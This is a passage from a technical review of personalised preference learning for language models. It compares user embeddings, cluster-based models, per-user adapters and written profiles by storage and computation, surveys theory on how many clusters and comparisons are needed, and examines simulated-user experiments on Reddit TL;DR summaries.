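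Li and colleagues' paper gives the rank of the adapter but not the matrices it covers. The README of their code, HumainLab's *P-RLHF*, doesn't name them either, but it specifies version 0.12.0 of PEFT, a software library for training adapters. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, which documents a later version, suggests that PEFT adapts only the query and value matrices by default. If Li and colleagues kept that default and used T_u = 10, the claim would fail. With T_u at 7 or less, it would hold even for the smallest adapter, though only narrowly at 7. The paper and the README leave both choices open, so they don't settle whether the claim is correct.

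The individual user model is larger than the adapter whichever matrices are adapted. It has 61.5 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the largest of the three adapters and 18 times as many as the smallest. So in the same PRISM experiment, at T_u = 10, one of the user models that Li and colleagues trained was much larger than the adapter it accompanied, and was small only relative to the base model's 8 billion frozen weights. The cluster-based model with K = 100 is between the adapters in size, with a fifth as many parameters as the largest and one and a quarter times as many as the smallest.

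Counting frozen weights can also reverse a comparison between methods. Chen and colleagues report that one version of PAL has about 6.3 billion fewer parameters than P-DPO on the summarisation data. Nearly all of that gap must be the frozen weights of P-DPO's base model, GPT-J 6B, because P-DPO trained only a rank-8 adapter and a user model there, which come to millions of parameters. This version of PAL trains the whole of a smaller network, OPT-350M, with a few layers on top, so it trains more parameters than P-DPO. PAL's count also leaves out the language model that would write the replies.

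### Storage and the cost of a reply

Clustering saves storage but doesn't reduce the computation needed for a reply. To answer one person, a system with an individual user model reads only that person's row of the table. A cluster-based system reads the person's K weights and mixes the centres, which takes about 410,000 multiplications at K = 10. This is negligible next to the roughly 8 billion the base model needs for every token, and the system can do the mixing once and reuse the result for the whole conversation.

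After that, both systems do the same work, and the base model processes T_u extra vectors in each. Li and colleagues limited the text in their PRISM experiment to 800 tokens, so ten extra vectors lengthen the longest inputs by about 1%. The adapter adds no computation, because all users share it and the operator can merge it into the base model's weights. Requests from different users can then go through the same network in one batch, since all user-specific information is in the input.

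Generating a reply uses only one row of the individual table, so the table doesn't have to sit in a graphics processor's scarce memory. At two bytes per number, the table takes 82 gigabytes for a million users, which fits on an ordinary disk, and each row is 82 kilobytes.

Training needs more memory because Adam, the usual optimisation method, keeps two running averages for every trained parameter, in addition to the parameter and its gradient. At four bytes per value, that makes 16 bytes per parameter. The individual table for a million users would need about 655 gigabytes, whereas the processors that Li and colleagues used have 80 gigabytes each. The cluster-based model would need 167 megabytes at K = 10. A careful implementation of the individual table can narrow the gap by keeping most rows on disk, since a batch of comparisons involves only a few users, but it would still have to move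 rows back and forth throughout training, which the cluster-based model avoids.

### Separate adapters, merged models and written profiles

Training an adapter for each user personalises the network more directly. A rank-8 adapter on Llama 3 8B has between 3.4 and 21 million parameters, which is 83 to 512 times as many as an individual embedding. The adapters' combined parameter count exceeds the base model's at about 2,400 users with the smallest adapters, or fewer than 400 with the largest. Adapters can change the network in ways that ten input vectors may not be able to, so they may personalise it better in return for the extra storage.

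Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, reduce the number of parameters per user by letting users' adapters share components. If all users shared one of the two thin matrices in each query and value adapter and kept their own version of the other, each user would need 1.3 or 2.1 million parameters, depending on which matrix was shared. That is still at least 32 times the size of an individual embedding.

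Personal adapters also complicate serving. Hugging Face notes that merging an adapter into the base model removes the delay the adapter adds. But the merged model suits only one user, so the operator must either store a full model for each user or keep the adapters separate and accept some extra computation.

Other methods train several language models, one for each kind of preference, and merge them to suit the user. Li and colleagues cite Personalized Soups, whose dataset covers three dimensions of preference (expertise, informativeness and style) with two opposite preferences on each. Six rank-8 adapters, one for each preference, have between 20 and 126 million parameters in total, regardless of the number of users. If each user picks one side of every dimension, their preferences come down to three two-way choices, so eight merged models cover everyone.

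In storage, this is much like a cluster-based user model with larger centres, because users share a few large components and each adds very little. Li and colleagues object that someone has to define the dimensions in advance, whereas their centres are learned from the comparisons.

They also argue that training c language models takes c times the trainable parameters of one, far more than one language model plus a user model. That is true of their cluster-based model with ten centres, which has 21.4 million trainable parameters with the largest adapter, compared with 42 million for two such adapters. But their individual model with T_u = 10 has 82 million, nearly as many as four of these adapters. With the smallest adapter, the individual model has as many trainable parameters as 19 adapters of that size.

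A system can put a written profile of the user in the prompt for the language model to interpret, so it needs no learned vector for that user. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* presents PLUS, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to summarise each user's preferences. Llama 3's tokeniser averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text, so a 200-token profile takes up about 800 bytes. That is a hundredth of the size of an individual embedding, but 40 times the size of ten user weights.

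The table compares the methods for Llama 3 8B. It leaves out the base model, the single adapter that P-RLHF trains for all users, and the model that writes the profiles.

| Method | Numbers shared by all users | Added by each user | Extra tokens in each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual embeddings | 40,960 | 40,960 numbers | 10 |
| Cluster-based, K = 10 | 409,610 | 10 numbers | 10 |
| One adapter per user | none | 3.4 to 21 million numbers | none |
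| Six adapters, merged to order | 20 to 126 million | 3 choices | none |
| Written profile of 200 tokens | none | about 800 characters | 200 |

The profile's overhead is its tokens, which the base model has to process at every call. P-RLHF has this overhead too when it includes a text about the user, as it did on PRISM, and its soft prompt adds to it.

A server can avoid reprocessing the profile by storing the keys and values that the network computed for it, but this takes a lot of space. Llama 3 8B produces 65,536 of these numbers per token, so a 200-token profile needs 13 million, about as many as a personal adapter has. A ten-vector soft prompt needs 655,000, which is 16 times as many as the prompt itself contains, and storing them would cancel the reduction achieved by clustering. It makes more sense to keep them only while a conversation lasts.

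Putting the soft prompt before the text also adds computation, because everything the network computes for a token depends on what came before it. So an operator that gives all its users the same 1,000 tokens of instructions can't process them once and reuse the result for everyone. A written profile can go after the shared instructions. A soft prompt could go there too, but Li and colleagues trained their model with the user embedding at the front, so the operator would probably have to retrain it with the new order.

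## What theory says about how many clusters and how much data are needed

At PRISM's scale, storage gives little reason to prefer a cluster-based model, so it is worth using only if it predicts preferences better. A few centres can't reproduce everyone's preferences exactly, even with unlimited data (approximation error), and limited data leave the centres and user weights slightly wrong (estimation error). Adding centres reduces approximation error but increases estimation error, so the best number of centres, K, depends on how people's preferences vary and how many comparisons each person makes.

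The preference-learning theorems below concern rewards that are linear in a vector of weights, as with a linear reward head. They don't cover Li and colleagues' soft prompt, which affects the reward nonlinearly.

### The best possible approximation with K centres

Suppose every user's true preference vector is known, and let E be the table with one row for each of the m users and d columns. The singular value decomposition writes E as a sum of rank-one tables, and the singular values ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … measure their sizes. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that keeping the K largest terms gives the best approximation of rank K, and that its error is the sum of the discarded squared singular values:

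$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(\hat E)\le K}\ \sum_{i,c}\big(E_{ic}-\hat E_{ic}\big)^2 \;=\; \sum_{j>K}\rho_j^2.$$

In the six-user example with mixed weights, the squared singular values are 24.1, 12.4 and 0, which add up to 36.5, the sum of all the squared entries. One centre leaves an error of 12.4, about a third of the total, and two centres leave none.

How quickly the singular values fall depends on the people, and the theorem doesn't specify it. Ten centres miss 90% of a table with 100 equal singular values, but only 0.1% of one in which each squared singular value is half the one before.

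The sum also weights errors in every coordinate equally, although some coordinates hardly affect choices. If z is the difference between two replies' feature vectors, an error of e − ê in a user's vector changes the predicted reward gap by (e − ê)·z, so an error along a direction in which replies never differ doesn't affect predictions. Finding the best centres for prediction requires rescaling the columns of E by how much replies vary along each direction, then applying the theorem to the rescaled table.

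### Hard clusters and mixtures

Suppose that users differ in s traits, such as preferred formality or detail, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1. Hard clustering replaces each user's traits with those of the nearest centre. To keep the error on every trait within ε, each centre can cover only a cube with sides of 2ε, so covering the whole space takes ⌈1/(2ε)⌉ˢ centres. Other ways of measuring distance change the constant, but the number of centres still grows like (1/ε)ˢ. If each user is instead modelled as a weighted combination of centres, s + 1 centres can reproduce every user exactly, with one as a starting point and s for the directions.

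| Traits | Hard clusters, error up to 0.1 | Hard clusters, error up to 0.05 | Centres for exact mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 | 6 |

With five traits, the coarser standard requires more clusters than PRISM has users. Limiting the average error takes fewer clusters than limiting the worst error, but the average still falls slowly as clusters are added. Splitting a trait's range in half removes three quarters of its variance if users are spread evenly, and doing this for all s traits takes 2ˢ clusters. That is 32 clusters for five traits and 1,024 for ten, and a quarter of the variance remains.

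When preferences vary continuously, the boundaries between hard clusters are arbitrary. Two nearly identical users get different rewards if a boundary separates them, and everyone within a cluster gets the same reward even if their preferences differ. Hard clustering suits a population that falls into a few tight groups, because one centre per group is enough and each user needs only a label.

Mixtures also have a weakness, because s must be at least the number of linear dimensions in users' rewards, which can exceed the number of traits on which users differ. Suppose each user has an ideal length ℓ and a reply of length L gets the reward −(L − ℓ)² = −L² + 2ℓL − ℓ². As with PAL-A's distances, the last term cancels when a user compares two replies, so two shared functions, L² and L, are enough for any number of ideal lengths. Suppose instead that a reply gets a reward of 1 if it is within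 ten words of the ideal and 0 otherwise. If forty users have ideals of 25, 50, 75 and so on up to 1,000 words, no two of them accept the same reply, so their rewards are linearly independent and an exact model needs 40 centres. These users still differ only in ideal length, but their rewards change abruptly with it.

### Whether K has to grow with the number of users

Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, examined how far smoothness can limit the rank of a table. They assume that the entry in row i and column j is f(αᵢ, βⱼ) for a fixed function f. In a table of rewards, αᵢ would hold user i's traits and βⱼ the features of reply j. If f is an inner product of two vectors with s numbers each, as in a linear reward head, the rank is at most s, however large the table. If α and β are single numbers and f is smooth enough, they expand f in powers of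 β. The terms shrink so fast that keeping a number of them proportional to log(1/ε) approximates every entry to within ε, regardless of the table's size.

The number of terms the same expansion needs grows exponentially with the number of traits. Their main theorem instead gives a bound on the number of terms that, for a fixed maximum error in any entry, grows only as the logarithm of the number of rows and columns. They conclude that a table of film ratings may have low rank even if no small set of genres explains people's tastes, and warn researchers against reading meaning into low rank after the fact.

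Measuring error by the worst entry matters a great deal here. Suppose each of n users gives 1 to a different favourite among n replies and 0 to the rest, so that the users have nothing in common. By Eckart and Young's theorem, K centres leave a squared error of n − K out of a total of n. But a theorem of Udell and Townsend, which holds for any square table, implies that a table of rank about 72 log(2n + 1)/ε² comes within ε of every entry. For ε = 0.1, this rank is smaller than n once there are about 87,000 users. The approximation can still have small errors in billions of entries, and their total can be far larger than the total of the n entries equal to 1.

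*When big data actually are low-rank* (Budzinskiy, 2024) corrects Udell and Townsend's claim that their main theorem removes the dependence on the number of traits, s. The theorem is valid, but the constants in its bound depend on s and are larger than sˢ. With five traits and an error of 0.1 relative to the largest value of f, the bound guarantees a rank below n only for tables with more than three trillion rows and columns. Budzinskiy reduces the dependence on s to an exponential one but can't eliminate it.

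He does prove logarithmic growth that is independent of s for three narrower classes: suitably smooth functions of the inner product of the two vectors, suitably smooth functions of the distance between them, and positive-definite kernels that depend only on their difference. This seems promising for user models, since a linear reward head belongs to the first class and PAL-A's distance to an ideal point to the second, but the bounds are large. For plain inner products of vectors no longer than 1 and an error of 0.1, the logarithmic bound becomes useful only at 18,964 users and as many replies. It allows a rank of 21,713 at 100,000 users and 38,291 at a billion. LoRe's 4,096 features per reply already cap the rank at 4,096, so the logarithmic bound adds nothing for LoRe.

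Budzinskiy describes three stages as a table grows. At first the only guaranteed limit on the rank is the size of the table. The limit then grows logarithmically, provided there are enough traits for this stage to occur, and finally becomes a constant set by the number of traits. So K need not grow indefinitely with m if new users differ from each other along the same traits as existing users and their rewards depend smoothly on those traits. If new users bring new traits, such as a language that no existing user speaks, the rank can rise again. These limits are far too high to justify ten centres for 1,500 people, and only data on those people's preferences can show whether ten are enough.

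### Estimation error when each person makes few comparisons

Counting a design's free parameters gives the amount of data it needs, up to constants. Suppose that the features of the replies are standardised and uncorrelated, and that each comparison measures the reward gap with a noise variance of 1. After N comparisons per user, each of the d coordinates of a user's preference vector has an error variance of about 1/N, so fitting each user separately gives a squared error of about d/N per user. For m users, these fits form a table of md entries, each with noise variance of about 1/N. Fitting a model with p free parameters to this table leaves a total squared error from noise of roughly p/N, or p/(mN) per user. The model also adds error for whatever it can't represent.

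With hard clustering, p = Kd. With mixtures of K centres, p = mK + dK − K², where K² is the redundancy between weights and centres and is small enough to ignore. The squared errors per user are therefore about

$$\text{individual: } \frac{d}{N}, \qquad \text{hard clusters: } \frac{dK}{mN} + V_{\text{hard}}, \qquad \text{mixtures: } \frac{K}{N} + \frac{dK}{mN} + V_{\text{mix}}.$$

V_hard is the average squared distance between users and the centres of their clusters. V_mix is the variation that K directions don't capture. By the Eckart–Young theorem, its minimum is the sum of the discarded ρ² values divided by m. The K/N term is the error from learning each person's K weights from that person's comparisons alone, so adding more users doesn't reduce it.

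With d = 100, m = 1,500 and K = 10, the noise terms are as follows.

| Comparisons per user | Individual | Hard clusters, before V_hard | Mixtures, before V_mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.033 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.0033 | 0.053 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.00033 | 0.0053 |

Mixtures beat separate fits when

$$V_{\text{mix}} < \frac{d - K - dK/m}{N}.$$

At 20 comparisons per user, mixtures do better than separate fits as long as V_mix is below about 4.5. If V_mix is 0.1, separate fits overtake mixtures at about 890 comparisons per user. The median user has far fewer than that in PRISM (19) and Community Alignment (67), but the ten busiest TL;DR workers average 2,330. With only ten users, sharing data also reduces noise less, because each cluster centre is estimated from so few people. At K = 5, mixtures have about half as much noise as separate fits with ten users, but would have about a twentieth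 as much with 1,500.

For the same K, hard clusters beat mixtures when V_hard exceeds V_mix by less than K/N, which is 0.5 in the 20-comparison example. K/N falls as each person provides more comparisons, so the advantage of learning only a label for each person shrinks.

However, the figure of 5 for separate fits is an unfair benchmark. Suppose the average squared distance between a user's vector and the population mean is 1. Giving every user the mean vector would then produce an error of only 1. With 20 comparisons and 100 coordinates, infinitely many vectors fit a user's choices equally well, so any sensible method adds a penalty that pulls the estimate towards the mean. If the spread is S and the noise is v, the best amount of pull gives an error of Sv/(S + v). For separate fits, S is 1 and v is 5, so the error is 5/6, or about 0.83.

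The next table applies the same penalty to the weights of a mixture and compares two populations with S = 1. One consists of ten tight groups, and the other is spread evenly along ten equally important traits. The mean and each user's correct cluster are assumed to be known.

| Method | Ten tight groups | Ten continuous traits |
|---|---|---|
| Same vector for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate fits with a penalty | 0.83 | 0.83 |
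| Hard clusters | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mixtures of ten centres | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In the continuous population, hard clustering that splits traits in half works best with 32 clusters. Using 1,024 clusters would lower V_hard to 0.25, but each cluster would have one or two members, and the noise would rise to 3.4.

The calculations above use a noise variance of 1, but real comparisons carry less information. A choice between two replies has only two possible outcomes, and under the Bradley-Terry model the noise variance is at least 4. With a variance of 4, separate fits have an error of 0.95 and mixtures 0.80. Hard clusters have an error of 0.13 in the grouped population and 0.88 in the continuous one. The methods rank in the same order as before, but with 20 comparisons per user, mixtures remove only a fifth of the error of treating everyone alike.

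The formula for mixtures also gives a rule for choosing K. Without a penalty, adding a direction adds (1 + d/m)/N in noise and removes ρ²/m of discarded variation, so it reduces the error only if ρ²/m is larger. In the example, the added noise is 0.053 at a noise variance of 1 and 0.21 at a variance of 4. Since the total spread is 1, at most 18 directions can be worth including in the first case and four in the second. More users reduce the added noise only slightly, to 1/N at best, whereas doubling the comparisons per person halves it. The number of centres worth learning therefore depends mainly on how many comparisons each person provides.

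### Assigning users to the likeliest reward model

In practice, nobody knows in advance which cluster a user belongs to. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give an algorithm that learns the clusters and the assignments together. It starts from a factor model much like LoRe, in which a learned function reduces a pre-trained network's d numbers per reply to s shared features. The algorithm then keeps the features fixed and looks for K weight vectors, θ₁ to θ_K, that maximise

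$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{k}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_{\theta_k}\big(\text{user } i\text{'s choice in comparison } j\big).$$

The system assigns each user to the reward model that gives that user's choices the highest probability, then fine-tunes a separate language model for each cluster. Park and colleagues also offer a practical version that uses DPO and alternates between assigning users and refitting the clusters.

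For example, suppose one cluster's reward model gives the longer reply a 70% chance in every comparison and another's gives it 30%. A user who picks the longer reply in 14 of 20 comparisons is nearly 900 times as likely under the first model. If users really do choose with these probabilities and ties are broken at random, 20 comparisons put about 3% of them in the wrong cluster, while five comparisons misplace 16%. If the two models say 60% and 40%, even 20 comparisons misplace 19%. The hard-clustering formula leaves out this cost, which is greatest when clusters are close together. (Mistakes between close clusters also do the least harm.)

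Their guarantee for the algorithm concerns the average shortfall, meaning how much less reward users get from their cluster's language model than from the best one for them. Up to constants, and with smaller terms omitted, the shortfall is at most

$$\left(\frac{sK\log(N/s)}{N} \;+\; \frac{s\,C}{mN} \;+\; \bar\Delta^{\,2}\right)^{1/4},$$

where C measures how complicated the shared reward functions are, and Δ̄ is the average discrepancy between a user's data and the pooled data of that user's cluster. More clusters increase the first term and reduce the last, much as in the simpler sum of noise and spread.

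But the theorem is much weaker than that sum suggests. Because of the fourth root, halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data, where a square root would take four times. The first term doesn't shrink as users join, even though the purpose of clustering is to pool their data. With s = 10, K = 10 and N = 20, that term is about 3.5 before the constants, so the bound is of little use for a dataset like PRISM. Park and colleagues attribute the slow rate to their proof, which has to hold for every possible assignment of users to clusters, so the algorithm may do better than its guarantee.

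They credit the idea for the algorithm to Mansour and colleagues, who in 2020 clustered users in federated learning, where many devices train models together without pooling their raw data. The lemma that produces the sK/N term also comes from that work.

For the factor model without clusters, Park and colleagues prove a stronger result. The shortfall falls at a square-root rate, and for linear features its square has the same two terms as the formula for mixtures, each multiplied by s, ignoring logarithms. They also prove that in the worst case no method can reduce a user's shortfall below the order of √(s/N). This supports the simple count on the point that matters most for K, which is that each person must supply comparisons in proportion to the number of weights learned for them.

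### PAL's guarantee

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for PAL-A, for the case in which its learned function is linear. The system then has to learn a measure of distance between replies, which is a d × d matrix shared by all users, as well as the K prototypes and each user's weights. Their theorem bounds the excess risk, the difference between the expected loss of the fitted model and that of the best model of the same form. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

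$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + Kd + Km}{mN}}.$$

Once there are on the order of d² users, the comparisons needed to learn the shared matrix are spread over enough people that the bound becomes √(K/N), and each user needs a number of comparisons proportional to K. An earlier method by Canal and colleagues, which learns a separate ideal point for each user, needs a number proportional to d.

The condition on m requires about 10,000 users when d = 100, and about 17 million with 4,096 features. Most of these users are needed to learn the distance between replies, so a model that took the distance as given wouldn't need them. The constants in the bound are also large. For a loss that never changes faster than its input, with d = 100, K = 10 and 10,000 users, the full bound drops below 1, the highest possible loss, only at about 15,000 comparisons per user. The theorem describes how the need for data grows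 with K, but a developer can't use it to determine whether 20 comparisons are enough.

A companion theorem covers people who were absent from training. In its bound, the K/N part depends on the new person's own comparisons. The shared part is (d² + dK²)/m. Adding existing users reduces this part, but collecting more comparisons from each doesn't. This makes sense because the prototypes have to suit new people, and 1,000 comparisons from one person reveal little about how others vary.

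Excess risk does not include V_mix. If many users lie outside the region that the K prototypes enclose, even the best PAL model fits their preferences poorly, but the excess risk in the theorem can still be small.

### Testing which users to pool

To improve one person's reward, a system can pool data from people similar enough to that person to make pooling worthwhile, without dividing the whole population into clusters. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari et al., 2025) proposes an algorithm of this kind, Off-C²PL, which works from a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

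Off-C²PL fits a vector θ̂ to each user's own comparisons and calculates a confidence radius CI, a limit on how far θ̂ is likely to be from the truth. It links users u and v only if

$$\lVert\hat\theta_u - \hat\theta_v\rVert < \hat\gamma - \alpha\,(\mathrm{CI}_u + \mathrm{CI}_v), \qquad \alpha \ge 1,$$

where γ̂ is the largest difference in preferences that the operator is willing to accept. The test is deliberately cautious. Two users with similar estimates but little data stay apart, because their true preferences might still differ by more than γ̂. The algorithm then pools a user's comparisons with those of everyone directly linked to that user and fits the vector again. Since each person has a separate set of links, the pools can overlap, and they needn't form clusters in the usual sense.

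The confidence radius depends on the direction in which a user's comparisons are least informative. A user who has judged a thousand pairs that differ only in length still has a large radius, because those comparisons give no information about other preferences, such as tone.

Liu and colleagues split their bound on the shortfall into noise and bias. In the special case where the data cover every direction adequately, it is proportional to

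$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_{\text{pool}}}} + \hat\gamma\sqrt{\eta},$$

where N_pool is the number of pooled comparisons and η is the share of them that comes from people with different preferences. A higher γ̂ brings in more comparisons but also more of the wrong ones. If γ̂ is no greater than the smallest gap between any two true clusters, η is zero and only noise remains. When preferences vary continuously, there is no such gap, and every neighbour counts as a slightly different person. The bound still allows pooling in that case, at the price of some bias.

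The cautious test works poorly for people with very little data, who could benefit most from pooling. The analysis assumes that preference vectors have a length of at most 1, so two of them can't differ by more than 2. If a user has made fewer comparisons than there are coordinates, some direction has no data, and the formula gives a confidence radius above 7 for every setting that the theorem permits. Two such users can be linked only if γ̂ is above 14, which would mean accepting any difference in preferences, so the test can't use their data to identify whom they resemble. The median PRISM user made 19 comparisons, so the guarantee is useful for that user only if something else first reduces the number of features to fewer than 20.

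Liu and colleagues gave users far more data in their experiments. The simulated test had 40 users in eight clusters, 768 features and up to 1,000 comparisons per user. Users in the same cluster differed slightly. Off-C²PL's shortfall was 95% smaller than that of a single model for everyone, 88% smaller than that of k-means (a standard hard-clustering method), and only 3.4% smaller than that of separate models for each user. Liu and colleagues report that the separate models were clearly worse with few comparisons and became competitive once they used more than 80% of the data.

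In the Reddit TL;DR experiment, which used labellers with more than 1,000 annotations each, the improvement over separate fits was 86%, and about 400 comparisons per person brought the shortfall close to zero. But the true best policy for a real person is unknown, so the researchers fitted one to the full dataset and measured the shortfall against that. The result shows how quickly the algorithm approaches another fitted model, which is easier than predicting choices that neither model has seen. Under the linking test, a low γ̂ keeps users apart, although the paper's discussion of how the threshold affects results says that it merges unrelated users.

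An extension of the algorithm asks the user new questions, choosing pairs of replies that differ along the direction with the least data. If the data cover one direction much less than the rest, one such comparison can be worth up to d ordinary ones. After starting with 20% of the data and asking 500 questions, this version had a smaller shortfall than one that asked random questions, by 58% on TL;DR and 18% on the simulated data. If the operator can ask users questions, choosing them well may therefore be an easier way to make up for scarce data than improving the clustering.

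### Assumptions that real data may break

| Result | Rewards | Differences between users | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udell and Townsend; Budzinskiy | smooth functions of bounded traits | any | none, since the table is already known |
| Park and colleagues, factor model | linear in s learned features | spread evenly over all s directions | same sources of replies for all users; good coverage |
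| Park and colleagues, clusters | the same | the same | coverage of any policy the system might choose |
| Chen and colleagues | PAL-A with a linear map | weights non-negative and summing to one | replies drawn evenly from a sphere |
| Liu and colleagues | linear in d known features | identical within clusters; a gap between clusters for the bias-free bound | no minimum, but poor coverage weakens the bound |

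Linearity is the easiest of these assumptions to defend, because a large network's features can represent complicated properties of text. The assumption fails when a preference depends on something missing from the features. If the features barely encode whether a reply is sarcastic, no weights can represent a dislike of sarcasm, however many comparisons the user makes.

The requirement that users spread evenly over all s directions rules out rare tastes. If only five people in 1,500 care about a certain property, a system has little data for learning the feature that describes it, and the theorem's good rate doesn't apply. The requirement also limits the guarantee for clusters, because people in K tight groups have preferences of rank at most K. The guarantee therefore holds for tight groups only if there are at least as many groups as features.

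Whether people form separate clusters at all depends on the population. TL;DR's labellers worked to shared criteria, so any groups among them may reflect how carefully they followed the instructions more than what they like. PRISM has so few comparisons per person that it would be hard to tell two groups from a smooth spread of preferences.

Real data most clearly break the assumptions about coverage. Two replies to one prompt share a topic and much of their wording, so their feature vectors lie close together, unlike independent draws from a sphere. Park and colleagues assume that all users judge replies from the same sources, but PRISM's participants chose their own subjects. Their measure of discrepancy compares whole datasets, including the prompts, so two participants with identical tastes could count as very different if one asked about abortion and the other about recipes.

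The comparisons also have to cover the kinds of replies that a personalised model will go on to write. If one kind is missing, an error in the reward for those replies goes unnoticed until the language model starts producing them. Community Alignment is less exposed to these problems than PRISM because it has shared prompts and more varied replies.

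## Experiments with simulated users

Simulated users let researchers test these methods where the theorems' assumptions hold. Because the researchers choose each user's preferences, they know the right answer to every comparison, and a wrong prediction can't be due to a careless annotator. But they also choose how much the users have in common. In one test of *PAFO*, 60% of users had one type of preference, 25% had another, and three rarer types accounted for 5% each. If a cluster-based model succeeds on such a population, it has recovered groups that the researchers created. Its success isn't evidence that real people form groups like these.

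Having language models play the users doesn't remove this problem. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports only weak agreement between the groups found in real respondents' survey answers and those found in AI personas' answers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI simulators imitate some people more accurately than others, so training on the simulators' labels can leave some people's preferences poorly represented.

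### Longer or shorter summaries

In their most controlled test, Li and colleagues replaced every real choice in Reddit TL;DR with one generated by a fixed rule. Of the ten busiest workers, seven always preferred the longer of two summaries and three always preferred the shorter. The three who preferred shorter summaries supplied 29% of the training comparisons. The base model was GPT-J 6B, a language model from 2021, already fine-tuned to write summaries. It received no text about the users, so it could learn their preferences only from their choices.

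The researchers then took new comparisons by the same workers and checked whether the model's implicit reward was higher for the summary the worker preferred. They repeated the test with 40 workers, 26 of whom preferred long summaries and 14 short ones. The table gives the share of correct predictions. Unless otherwise noted, each user embedding has ten vectors and α, the weight on the user-specific part of the loss, is 0.5.

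| Workers | User model | All comparisons | Workers who prefer long | Workers who prefer short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None (ordinary DPO) | 58.9% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| 10 | Individual | 91.0% | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| 10 | Cluster-based, K = 5 | 91.1% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| 10 | Cluster-based, K = 2 | 72.8% | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| 10 | Individual, one vector per user | 88.8% | 85.9% | 94.2% |
| 10 | Individual, α = 1 | 93.5% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
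| 10 | Individual, no generic embedding in the sum | 88.9% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| 40 | None (ordinary DPO) | 54.9% | 68.0% | 30.6% |
| 40 | Individual | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% |
| 40 | Cluster-based, K = 5 | 91.7% | 90.3% | 94.4% |

Ordinary DPO is a weaker baseline here than it could be. A single reward ranks a pair of summaries the same way for everyone, so when it favours the longer one, only the majority agrees. Always favouring the longer summary would score 68.5% in the ten-worker test, because the majority made 3,371 of the 4,921 test comparisons. DPO's reward favoured the longer summary only about three quarters of the time and scored 58.9%. Personalisation with five centres therefore gained 32 points over the single reward that Li and colleagues trained, but it would gain only about 23 over the best possible single reward. With two centres, the gain over the best possible single reward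 would be four points.

The ten-worker models all scored about 55% on comparisons from workers absent from training, below the 64% that always choosing the longer summary would have scored.

Li and colleagues also had the individual model summarise 50 posts. For the seven majority workers, it wrote longer summaries than GPT-J had written before this training. For the three minority workers, it wrote nothing. Li and colleagues count this as a success because an empty summary is the best one for a user who always prefers the shorter, and the training data contained no empty summaries to copy. The result shows that user embeddings can change what a model writes as well as how it scores text. But real readers who like short summaries also want them to be informative, and the simulated preferences were based only on length.

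The forty-worker test shows that five centres can serve four times as many users when the new users have the same two kinds of preference. The individual model did slightly better, so the test doesn't show that sharing centres improves predictions. This fits the theory, in which pooling helps most when each person contributes little data. The ten busiest workers averaged 2,330 training comparisons, and the thirty added for the larger test averaged 492. With hundreds of error-free examples of a single two-way preference from each user, there is little need for other users' data.

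The remaining rows show variations of the individual model. Using one vector per user instead of ten lowers accuracy by about two points, so most of the benefit comes from having any personal vector. Leaving the generic embedding out of each user's sum also lowers accuracy by about two points and slows learning, which suggests that users benefit from a common starting point even when their preferences conflict. Setting α to 1 removes the part of the loss that trains the generic embedding on everyone's choices. With this setting, accuracy for the ten workers rises by 2.5 points, but accuracy for unseen workers fluctuates widely during training.

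### Why two centres did worse than five

The two-centre model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance, although two centres should be enough for two kinds of user. Its accuracy also rose much more slowly during training than that of the other personalised models. Li and colleagues explain that more clusters make the model more flexible.

Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. If the seven majority workers in the trained individual model all used one majority worker's embedding, and the three minority workers all used one minority worker's embedding, accuracy should stay near 90%. An embedding that makes the model favour short summaries will do so whichever minority worker uses it. The ten workers would then have only two distinct embeddings, which two centres can store exactly, and the generic embedding could be a mixture of them. The two-centre model was not too small either,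 since its centres contain 20 vectors in total, while the individual model with one vector per user contains 11 and scored 88.8%.

The spread in accuracy among the minority workers also suggests that training failed to find good weights for some of them. Their mean accuracy was 51.2%, with a standard error of 9.3 points. With three workers, a standard error that large means accuracy was at least 60% for the best-predicted worker and at most 42% for the worst. All three have the same preference, so copying the best-predicted worker's weights to the other two would have improved their predictions without adding a centre. With five centres, the standard error was 0.2 points.

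More centres may help by giving training a better start. Suppose the user weights begin as independent random numbers. The two groups' average weights on each centre then differ a little by chance, and training can enlarge this difference until the groups have separate embeddings. If these averages start almost equal on every centre, the groups' opposing gradients largely cancel and the centres move mainly towards the majority. The chance that the total starting difference is less than half the typical difference on one centre is about 12% with two centres and about 0.2% with five. Extra centres also give the weights more directions to use before the centres have learned anything.

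This explanation is untested. Li and colleagues report how much accuracy varied between workers but not between repeated training runs, so the two-centre model may have had an unlucky random initialisation. Training it for longer than two passes through the data, or from several random initialisations, would help to tell these explanations apart. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports that a linear reward model reached 89% accuracy on planted preferences with either two non-negative centres or one signed centre, so opposed preferences don't always require spare centres. If training is the problem, a developer could train with more centres than the population needs and then compress the table of embeddings.

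### How disagreement changes the benefit

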